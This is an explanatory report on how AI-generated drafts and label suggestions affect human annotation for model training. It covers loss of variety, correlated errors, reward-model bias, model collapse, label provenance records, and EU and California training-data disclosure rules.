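| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| A few short ideas | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

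Offering a draft saved a fifth of the time and cost 6% of the variety, with only about half of the participants using it.

How much variety an editor restores depends on what the editor is free to change. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into planning, writing, and two rounds of reviewing and revising. GPT-4 Turbo did all the work except one role, which went to people:

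| What people did | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Revised the model's stories | 0.40 |
| Planned the story | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first version from the model's plan | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the model's stories | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

People who revised the stories closed about 60% of the gap in variety between all-model and all-human work. But their instructions encouraged them to add their own creativity, and they often removed or replaced parts of the plot. An annotator whose job is to correct mistakes would probably change less. People who only gave feedback and let the model rewrite added almost no variety. Meta's Llama 3 annotators also had the option of working this way.

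### Similar answers from different models

A company could restore variety by giving annotators drafts from several models if each model wrote differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is so for more than 70 models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time.

Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

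Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which is naturally very low. Two metaphors about time will have similar embeddings even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8. The models' answers are therefore unusually similar, but less so than the original comparison implied.

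In one sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could be imitating human writing faithfully. Neither study has a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to recruit one through crowdsourcing but suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers.

### How editing and review narrow the range

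Suppose 80% of a model's drafts about brown leaves give overwatering as the cause. That diagnosis is reasonable, so the annotator has no error to correct. Suggesting a different cause would mean replacing most of the answer, while small edits leave its structure and main idea in place.

Review can narrow the range further. If reviewers accept 90% of the overwatering answers but only 60% of the less familiar ones, the share of accepted answers that blame overwatering rises from 80% to 86%:

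0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.857

Reviewers may favor familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to prefer responses to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research showing a similar tendency in LLM judges, which preferred text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it. It also cites a study in which a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing.

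### Does the loss survive training?

Padmakumar and He warn that models trained on more uniform texts could spread the pattern, but they didn't train a model to test this. Neither did Doshi and Hauser, Nguyen and colleagues, or Li and colleagues. Their experiments show only what happens to a collection of assisted texts.

Indirect evidence suggests that at least some of the loss carries over to models trained on the edited answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of its target data, whether the model starts with less variety or more. Training on a narrow set of edited answers should therefore tend to narrow the model's answers, while training on a varied set could broaden them.

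A model can also reproduce repetition from a small part of its training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Researchers could directly measure how much of the loss of variety comes from the drafts by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with answers people wrote alone and the other with model drafts people edited. They could then collect many answers from each copy and compare their variety. Comparing the two copies matters because fine-tuning and preference training can reduce variety by themselves.

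### Evidence from wholly generated data

More is known about training on answers that models wrote without human editors. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They measured variety with embeddings on 15 tasks:

| Version | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in preference training | Left after all training |
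|---|---|---|---|
| Think, fine-tuned on reasoning examples from two models | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned on examples from a wider range of sources | 38% | 23% | 34% |

All percentages are shares of the base model's variety, and the last column includes a final stage of reinforcement learning. Versions that received only reinforcement learning kept 93%. The broader data seems to have delayed the loss, but the comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model.

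On creative writing, the variety of Think's word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories became more alike even though their wording varied more. A company that checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that variety had improved.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a set of basic programming problems, only 38% of the loss was among correct solutions, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A company should therefore measure variety among acceptable answers.

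### Model collapse and the replies

Model collapse can build up over several generations when each model trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. Rare content tends to disappear first. If an unusual answer makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained only on a sample that misses the answer has no example of it to learn from.

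Those experiments leave open what happens when developers keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoided collapse when each round added generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the generated share shrinks toward zero.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the debate, accumulating data prevents a model's errors from growing without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes that paper's result, even 0.1% generated data can stop further improvement. Errors can stop growing but stay higher than they would be with real data alone.

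*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, given enough samples and certain statistical assumptions. It also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. Another approach is to add new real data in every round, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites as an effective safeguard.

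Edited drafts fall between generated and fresh human data. Editors add knowledge the model lacked, so training on their answers should do less damage than training on unedited output. But if editors usually keep the draft's main idea, counting every edited answer as new human data overstates the protection these answers provide. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of human filtering to future research. In the meantime, keeping older answers written without model drafts in the training data is an inexpensive precaution.

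### Drafts from several models or personas

Having a model write from different points of view can make drafts more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots written by a model using ten different personas. The resulting stories were as varied as those by people working alone.

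Nguyen and colleagues tested personas together with drafts from five different models. For people editing drafts, they estimated how much each change added, as a percentage of the variety of unassisted work:

| Task | Adding personas | Then adding four more models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +7.6 points | −3.2 points | +4.4 points |
| Stories | +8.8 points | +4.8 points | +13.5 points |

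Using more models increased variety in stories but not in explanations, as one would expect if different models often produce the same ideas. A company may gain more by changing the instructions than by paying for another model.

Rewording a prompt also has limits. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about a third of the metaphors they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. An eccentric persona could also make a draft answer to a factual question less accurate. For the houseplant example, asking for separate drafts on watering, light, pests and root damage would be more useful.

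### Outlines instead of full drafts

Evidence is mixed on whether variety survives when annotators are shown a few ideas but write the answer themselves. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, people who received ideas of three to five words wrote more varied explanations than people working alone, but slightly less varied stories. In Doshi and Hauser's study, giving people three-sentence plots made their stories more alike. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of metaphors, found that the loss of variety occurred mainly where AI supplied the ideas.

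The amount of detail may explain part of the difference. A three-sentence plot already settles the characters and the conflict, while a phrase of a few words leaves most decisions open. Nguyen and colleagues' participants could also ask for new ideas whenever they liked.

Alternatively, the annotator can write the outline and have the model turn it into a draft. In Li and colleagues' experiment, human plans closed about half of the gap in variety, and the finished stories were rated about as creative as the model's own. The model's later revisions gradually reduced the benefit, so the annotator should check that the final text still follows the plan.

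### Reserving a share to write from scratch

A company can also have people write some answers without any draft. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the variety of the combined set:

variety = (1 − x)² × U + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Here, x is the share of assisted answers. U is the average distance between two unassisted answers, A is the average distance between two assisted answers, and M is the average distance between an assisted answer and an unassisted one.

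Suppose the average difference is 0.8 between two unassisted answers (U), 0.8 between an unassisted and an assisted answer (M), and 0.4 between two assisted answers (A). If every annotator edits a model draft, the average difference across all pairs is 0.4. If 20% of answers come from people working without drafts, it rises to 0.544, which recovers 36% of the lost variety. If half do, it recovers 75%. The gain is smaller if assisted answers resemble many of the unassisted ones. With M at 0.6, having 20% of answers unassisted recovers only 20% of the loss.

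Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Variety was 84% of the unassisted level when half the participants accepted a finished answer from GPT-5.4. In a related test on two of the same tasks, the variety of GPT-5.4's answers alone was only 33% of the unassisted level.

The company should choose the reserved prompts at random, or the unassisted answers may cover only the easiest questions. Writing these answers needn't take longer, since Meta's annotators were faster without drafts on most types of question. But the average distance can rise while the most common answer stays common. If 80% of the training examples still start from similar drafts, the model will probably give the draft's answer most of the time.

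## How a model's influence on labels reaches the next model

Model drafts can reduce the variety of training data. They can also make the model's own mistakes more common in the labels, even when overall accuracy stays the same.

### The same accuracy with different errors

Suppose a model suggests answers to yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. A person working alone is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the model. With suggestions, the person accepts half of them without examining the item and answers the rest as if working alone. The total error rate doesn't change:

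0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%

What changes is where the errors fall:

| | Working alone | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the model is also wrong | 1 point | 5.5 points |
| Wrong where the model is right | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Total | 10 points | 10 points |

Of the 5.5 points, 5 come from wrong suggestions the person accepted without examining them, and 0.5 comes from items the person examined but still got wrong.

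This matters for training if the model's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose it always mislabels advice phrased as a question, which makes up 10% of the items, while people working alone label 90% of every kind of item correctly. Given enough examples labeled by people alone, a new model that learns the most common label for each kind makes no mistakes. When people see the first model's suggestions, 55% of their labels for advice phrased as a question are wrong, so the new model learns the wrong label and fails on 10% of all items. Errors in the labels for everything else fall from 10% to 5%, but the new model would have learned those labels anyway.

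Real human errors are less random than this. Annotators may all misread the same guideline, and more labels won't cancel out that mistake.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in real answers. They recruited 416 people to answer 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan was unsafe, and took the most common of three answers to each. Some people worked alone, some chose from up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet, and some worked through subtasks that Gemini had partly filled in.

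| Accuracy, alone → with help | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions that model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

On questions the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. The figures imply that the share of people's errors on questions Sonnet also got wrong rose from 59% to 72%. Seeing alternatives didn't help much. On two of the tests, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change.

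### Why a second model is a weak check

A company could use one model for label suggestions and train a different one, but the two may make many of the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for a person and a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve.

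Reading models' internal activity instead of their stated answers doesn't make their errors more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the stated answers of 15 open-weight models with those of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the stated answers. Two probes were both wrong on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for two models' stated answers, because the probes were more accurate.

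Some of this overlap may come from the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists several possible reasons why other judges repeated the confident errors of Jev, the grading model mentioned earlier, including shared training and unstated conventions among the human raters. A judge that reads the rubric literally would miss those conventions.

### Self-training and early mistakes

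Self-training is the extreme case, in which a model learns from a small set of human labels, labels the remaining data, and then trains on its own answers. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes the main weakness of self-training, confirmation bias. The model fits its own wrong labels, which makes it more likely to repeat them.

Unexamined suggestions can start the same cycle when they come from an earlier version of the model in training, as Meta's drafts did. In the example above, if people accept a share *a* of suggestions unexamined, the share of wrong labels for advice is:

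a + (1 − a) × 10%

The share of wrong labels passes one half when *a*, the share of suggestions people accept, is about 44%. If people accept 50%, the next model learns the mistake and suggests it again. If they accept 40%, only 46% of the labels are wrong, so the next model learns the right answer. In the following round, 6% of the labels for advice are wrong. Real models don't switch this cleanly between answers, but a small difference in how carefully people check suggestions can decide whether a mistake persists.

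The starting model's quality matters for the same reason. *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection* (2023) notes that self-training works best when the model has already learned reasonably well from human labels but can still improve. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), confirmation bias gets stronger as human labels become scarcer, and extra correct labels help most early in training. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) says this bias often stops models from improving after a few rounds.

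One remedy is to show the model human labels more often. With 500 human-labeled images in a training set of 50,000, a batch of 100 contains one on average. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* recommends a minimum number of human-labeled images per batch, so that each training step includes some reliable labels. This wouldn't help if the 500 labels were model-assisted and repeated the model's mistakes.

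### What a reward model learns

A reward model can learn the suggesting model's preferences as if they were people's. Suppose people are evenly split between longer and shorter answers, but the suggesting model always picks the longer one. If half the annotators accept that suggestion unexamined, 75% of the recorded choices favor the longer answer. Under the usual reward formula, longer answers then score 1.1 points higher, although people had no overall preference. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to write longer answers.

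A model can influence the next one even when annotators label without model assistance. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that a reward model can learn to favor a trait that annotators don't prefer if the model writing the responses tends to show that trait in its better answers. Reward models also usually start from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained from different base models inherited those models' value biases, in experiments that controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

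When a model supplies the preferences directly, its accuracy also limits the quality of the data. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA raise this objection to datasets labeled by GPT-4, which chose the right response 86% of the time on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Reward models trained on NVIDIA's human-labeled data scored about 10 points higher than the previous best on two newer tests. This is evidence that careful human data is valuable, but NVIDIA didn't have a model label the same pairs for comparison, and its prompts and quality controls differed from those of earlier datasets.

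Adding some human preferences to a large generated set doesn't necessarily correct the bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it during DPO training:

corrected loss = average loss on AI-labeled pairs − average of (loss with the AI's label − loss with the person's label) on human-labeled pairs

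The second average includes weights for cases where different models wrote the responses in the two sets. The method extends the idea behind prediction-powered inference from estimating totals to training. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it did better than mixing the two kinds of label, although the tests used a model's labels in place of human labels where none were available.

If people's choices are used to measure and correct an AI's bias, people must choose without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the AI picks the longer response in 80% of pairs and people pick it in 50%, so the measured bias is 30 points. If half the people had instead accepted the AI's choice without checking it, people overall would have picked the longer response in 65% of pairs. The measured bias would then be only 15 points, and correcting for it would leave half of the real bias in place.

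### Human-checked and automatic image labels

Meta trained a smaller version of SAM 3 on different amounts of two datasets. One was SA-Co/HQ, in which people corrected many of the labels, and the other was the fully automatic dataset. All the versions also trained on existing public datasets. Carion and colleagues report these scores out of 100:

| Data added | All test images | General captions | Food and drink |
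|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| 1% of human-checked | 34.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| 100% of human-checked | 45.5 | 40.3 | 53.3 |
| 1% of automatic | 30.1 | 31.0 | 26.2 |
| 45% of automatic | 32.8 | 34.5 | 30.1 |

On the full test, 1% of the human-checked data (about 50,000 images) was more useful than 45% of the automatic data (about 17.5 million). Much of this advantage came from the human-checked data covering the same topics as the test, which the automatic data didn't. On general captions, which both datasets covered, 1% of either gave almost the same score. The human-checked data still reached a higher score there, which Carion and colleagues attribute to human correction. Adding automatic data to all the human-checked data raised the overall score from 45.5 to 47.4.

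In a second experiment, which controlled for subject matter, Meta left food and drink out of the training data for SAM 3 and its AI verifiers, then labeled new food images in three ways. One set kept the model's masks unchecked, another kept only those that passed the AI verifiers, and the third had masks that people had checked and corrected. When Meta mixed each set in equal parts with its general high-quality data, training on the AI-verified labels eventually worked as well as training on the human-corrected ones, while training on the unchecked masks worked much worse. Without the general data, all three sets gave worse results, and the gap between AI-verified and human-corrected labels widened. The automatic labels therefore required no human work on food, but they still relied on people's earlier work on other subjects. All three sets started from the model's masks, so the experiment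 can't show whether doing so had any lasting effect.

*Taurus* (2026) trained models to outline structures in CT scans. Models trained on generated labels performed much worse than those trained on human labels. Reviewing the generated labels helped on one dataset but made no difference on another, where 13 of the 78 training labels had orientation errors that the editing tool couldn't fix.

### A direct comparison of assisted and unassisted labels

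Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, report one of the few tests of how label suggestions affect a model trained on the resulting labels. They divided 21 students into three groups to label tweets as supporting, opposing, neutral about or unrelated to government measures. One group worked without suggestions, while the other two saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labeled tweets. For one of these two groups, the researchers kept retraining the model on each student's own labels.

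On check items, the unassisted students were 71% accurate and the two assisted groups 91% and 83%. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each group's labels, leaving out the check items. Both classifiers trained on assisted labels did better on the expert data than the one trained on unassisted labels.

This shows that a model can pass expert judgement on to less experienced annotators. But the final test used the same expert tweets that had trained the suggestion model. The check items also came from those tweets, which helps explain why 97% of the first assisted group's suggestions were right on these items. The model was only 68% accurate on expert tweets it hadn't trained on. A fair test would need expert labels that weren't used to train the model.

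### How much human text and preference data to buy

Replacing most human examples with model-written ones can do little harm if some human examples remain. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested this on fact-checking and question answering, using examples written by GPT-3.5 and keeping the total number of training examples fixed. On nearly all of the eight datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it sharply. Including 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably gave better performance than training on generated examples alone.

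By a typical estimate, matching the gain from another 200 human examples would take about 240 generated ones on one dataset and 37,000 on another. The larger figure is rough because it comes from extending a fitted curve, but it suggests that some human examples contain something that more generated data doesn't supply. Variety doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the generated examples were about as varied as the human ones.

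Human preference labels can be poor value on a small budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference costs $1.30 and a generated pair with an AI preference costs 1 or 2 cents. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human preferences or about 98,000 generated pairs about helpfulness.

Three small open models trained on generated data got most of the benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance leveled off or fell. HelpSteer3's human data beat the best generated result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched the generated data. The source of the human data also mattered, since training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse.

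Mixing the two kinds of data didn't help either. On summaries, Llama won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference answers when trained on mixtures, 59% when trained on human data alone, and 72% when trained on the best generated data. The experiments measured different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Ashok and May. Ashok and May kept the number of examples fixed and tested models against human-written answers, while Banerjee and colleagues fixed the budget and had a language model choose the winners.

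That judge could have favored the models trained on generated data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges prefer models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Banerjee and colleagues used different model families for the judge and the generated data, which should reduce this bias, but different models can still share preferences. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) found that consistent AI preferences didn't necessarily match real user engagement and may overweight explicitly logical presentation. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that overall agreement with people can hide such biases. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with two human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other, but the check covered only 50 comparisons per task, too few to rule out a modest bias.

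### The dispute over independence

The case for assisted labels is strongest when the model is more accurate than the annotators. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and people 10%, annotators who accept half the suggestions unexamined lower their error rate from 10% to 6%. Only 1.1 of those 6 points are on items the model gets wrong. Having annotators work without suggestions would keep their judgement independent but add errors to the training data. Suggestions can also correct mistakes that many people share. In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points.

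The opposing argument is that people's labels matter most where the model is wrong, because those are the only labels that can correct it. In the same example, people working alone would correct 90% of the model's errors, but only 45% if they accepted half the suggestions without checking them. Average accuracy would still improve, so the company might not notice the lost corrections, which could also be the important ones. In Shi and colleagues' study, accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

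A company also needs independent judgements to establish that a model outperforms its annotators, especially on preferences, where the standard is what people choose. The evidence so far favors pre-labeling for routine tasks when the answers can be checked and the model has been shown to be accurate. For preference data and safety judgements, the loss of corrections is a stronger reason to have people answer before they see the model's label.

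### An experiment to settle it

None of these studies compares all the alternatives on equal terms. A better experiment would randomly assign the same items to four conditions:

1. Annotators work alone.
2. Annotators see suggestions from the model that will train on the labels.
3. Annotators see suggestions from another developer's model.
4. The model labels the items without people.

Researchers would train identical copies of the model on each set and test them on new items labeled by experts who had seen no model output. Testing on assisted labels would inflate the assisting model's score, as Schroeder and colleagues showed. For preference data, the test should use new choices by people who resemble the chatbot's users. The researchers should compare the conditions with equal numbers of labels and again with equal budgets, because assistance could make labels worse but produce enough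 extra ones to compensate.

The most informative result would be accuracy on items the suggesting model got wrong. If assisted labels are better supervision, condition 2 should beat condition 1 overall without doing much worse on those items. If independence matters more, condition 2 should repeat more of the suggesting model's mistakes, and the gap should grow when each new model supplies the next round of suggestions. Condition 3 would show how much using a different model helps.

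The test would need to be fairly large. If the model that suggests labels is wrong on 10% of items, experts would have to label 2,000 items to find about 200 of its mistakes, and each condition's accuracy on those 200 would have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points.

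## Recording whether a label is human, assisted or generated

A laboratory that buys finished labels cannot choose which annotators see a model's suggestions, as researchers can in an experiment. It can compare assisted labels with unassisted ones only if the vendor kept a provenance record, which stores how annotators produced each label.

Recording where labels come from is a practice older than chatbots. *Overview of Annotation Creation* (2016), a guide to labeling language data, describes a record of how a label originated, who changed it, and how and in what order they did so, and notes that projects often overlook this task. Story Workbench, a tool it cites, was already storing the history and timing of every label in 2011.

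### A record for one edited answer

In the houseplant example, the annotator changed 2 of the 23 words in a model's draft. Suppose the tool also had the annotator type a short answer before showing the draft. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Photo 5521, "Why are the leaves turning brown?", opened 10:02:00 |
| Annotator | A-417, general annotator |
| Instructions | Guidelines version 4 |
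| First answer, saved 10:02:50 | "Probably too much water" |
| Model | Vendor's chat model 3.2, drafting prompt version 7 |
| Suggestion, shown 10:02:55 | "The leaves are probably turning brown because the plant needs more water. Water it every day and keep it near a sunny window." |
| Edits | "more" to "less" at 10:03:40, "day" to "week" at 10:03:50 |
| Time | 50 seconds before the first answer was saved, 95 seconds after the draft appeared |
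| Automatic review | Judge model 2.0, rubric version 5, score 85%, passed, feedback not shown to annotator |
| Human review | None |
| Final label, submitted 10:04:30 | "The leaves are probably turning brown because the plant needs less water. Water it every week and keep it near a sunny window." |

If a dataset tagged all of this only as "human", a buyer could not answer several practical questions. The tag would still be defensible, since a person wrote the correction and submitted the answer.

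One question is whether the annotator's judgement was independent. The annotator named overwatering as the cause in the first answer, five seconds before the model's draft appeared, so the diagnosis is an unassisted label even though the finished text is assisted. The laboratory could use the first answer to check the chat model's diagnoses, but it shouldn't use the finished text as a reference for scoring that model, because the model wrote 21 of the text's 23 words.

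The record should also show who checked the work. In this example only a model did, so a vendor that advertised the answer as "human-reviewed" would be wrong. Readers can also tell from the version numbers whether the judge and the drafting model are related, in which case they may share errors.

The record is most useful when someone finds an error later. Suppose the vendor discovers that version 3.2 of its model recommends sunny windows for plants that need shade. If the records show which model version drafted each answer, the vendor can find every answer that started from version 3.2 and still mentions a sunny window. If it has only "human" tags, it has to search the whole dataset and can't tell which answers got the mistake from the model.

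Even a full record shows only that the annotator left in the advice about the window, not whether they considered it. They could have spent the ninety-five seconds looking up the plant's light requirements or answering a text message.

The prompt version and the time at which the tool showed the suggestion are easy fields to leave out. The prompt version matters because the same model can make different suggestions under different instructions. *CALICO* (2026), a research system for labeling text with language models, stores successive versions of its prompts for people to inspect and refine. Without the time, independent answers that match the model's, such as those Gao and colleagues collected at Duolingo, look the same as accepted suggestions.

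### What existing tools and datasets keep

Meta's labeling platform stores several of these fields, including the model's draft and the source of each piece of feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, the source tags appear in the labeling interface, so they help the people who train a model only if the exported data includes them. A researcher who has only the exported data would also miss the rejected version of an answer that passed on the second attempt.

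Carion and colleagues at Meta divided the SAM 3 image data into a fully automatic set, the partly human-checked SA-Co/HQ, and SA-Co/EXT, which is harder to classify. They built SA-Co/EXT from 15 existing datasets with masks and used their own software to add phrases for objects that weren't in the images. The masks and phrases for one picture can therefore have different origins, so a single tag for the whole dataset, or even for each picture, isn't enough to record them.

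Research tools record more. *MEGAnno+* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which language models label text and people verify the results. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), which used the MEGAnno+ workflow to check the tags on 257 research papers, reports that the system keeps both the model's original predictions and people's corrections. Wang and colleagues point out that MEGAnno+ works only inside Jupyter notebooks, a programming environment, and doesn't manage a whole labeling operation. The video labeling study by Gutiérrez and colleagues kept the suggestions, edits and final labels of each annotator, but timed only whole sessions, so its records can't show how long anyone spent on a particular event.

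Recording a tool's settings is not enough to show whether a label was generated or assisted. *AIANO* (2026) lets a project set each field of a labeling form to "plain", "AI solo" or "human-AI collaborative". In AI solo mode, the model fills in the field and a person can then revise it. The label is assisted if someone looked at it and generated if nobody did, but the mode is the same in both cases.

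Commercial tools store many of the necessary facts, but these are easy to lose. Label Studio, a widely used labeling tool, can export the number of seconds spent on each task, according to HumanSignal's documentation. Label Studio's *Update prediction* shows that the tool can also link each prediction to a model version and a particular model run. Labelbox's *Export image annotations* lists label details and annotator performance details as separate export options, so a single setting can remove them from the file a customer receives.

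A record can also become wrong by accident. Encord, another labeling company, warns that its "last edited by" field updates only when someone changes a label in the company's editor. A program that changes a label has to update the field separately. If a vendor's script replaces a person's label with a model's without updating the field, the export will still list the person as the last editor.

### Documentation standards

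Several standards exist for describing datasets, but they weren't designed to trace individual labels. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, comes closest to covering assisted labels. Its questions for dataset creators include whether they observed the data directly or inferred it, for example through a model's guess at someone's age, and whether anyone verified the result. A creator could answer "a model labeled the images and people checked them", but that would describe the whole dataset without showing which labels people had changed.

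The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, has audited more than 1,800 text datasets, tracing their sources, licenses and creators and identifying those with model-generated text. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, has published standards with a field for the method that produced a dataset. Both help identify wholly generated data, but neither has a separate category for a label that a person accepted or edited after seeing a model's suggestion.

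Voluntary documentation is also patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% had a model card, the standard page describing a model and its data.

### What EU law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, and two of its sections are relevant to labels.

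Section 2.5 covers synthetic data, meaning data made by or for the provider to train the model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". Its examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Providers must say whether they used such data, in which modalities (such as text or images), and which general-purpose models on the market generated it. They must also give information about any other models they used, including their own unreleased ones. The section doesn't cover using AI "to clean or enrich data", such as writing text descriptions of images.

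In Section 2.6, the provider describes in its own words anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. The section's examples include human-generated data for reinforcement learning and datasets labeled by people the provider commissioned.

Assisted labels have no section of their own. An edited draft could belong in Section 2.5 because it is partly another model's output, or in Section 2.6 because a person was commissioned to produce it. A tag that a model suggested for a photograph and a person accepted might count as enrichment and fall outside Section 2.5. The general rule is to report a dataset only under its most relevant category. There is an exception for synthetic data, but no explanation of how much a person has to change before data stops being synthetic.

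The form also doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so a laboratory could fill it in truthfully without revealing whether people wrote 5% or 95% of its demonstrations.

### What California requires

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data since January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists twelve items. Three of them concern labels or synthetic data:

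- For datasets with labels, developers must describe "the types of labels used".
- They must say whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose.
- They must say whether they used "synthetic data generation". Explaining why is optional.

A developer could satisfy the first item by writing "helpfulness ratings", without saying who or what gave them. The definition of synthetic data generation also fits labels poorly. It covers a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". Artificial customer reviews modeled on real ones would clearly count, but a model's judgment that response A is better than response B may not, because it evaluates existing data without imitating it.

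The California law is broader in one respect. It defines training to include testing and validation, so developers also have to describe the data they use to evaluate models. Assisted labels in a test set can inflate a model's score, but the law doesn't require developers to identify them.

Applied to common kinds of data, the two sets of rules work out roughly as follows:

| Data | EU template | California |
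|---|---|---|
| Preferences from people who saw no suggestion | Section 2.6, in the provider's own words | Type of label |
| Preferences from a model | Section 2.5, naming the model if it is on the market | Type of label, and possibly "yes" on synthetic data |
| Model drafts that people edited | Unclear, could fit Section 2.5 or 2.6 | Possibly "yes" on synthetic data |
| Model-written descriptions added to photographs | Excluded from Section 2.5 | Whether and why the developer modified the data |

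### What developers have disclosed

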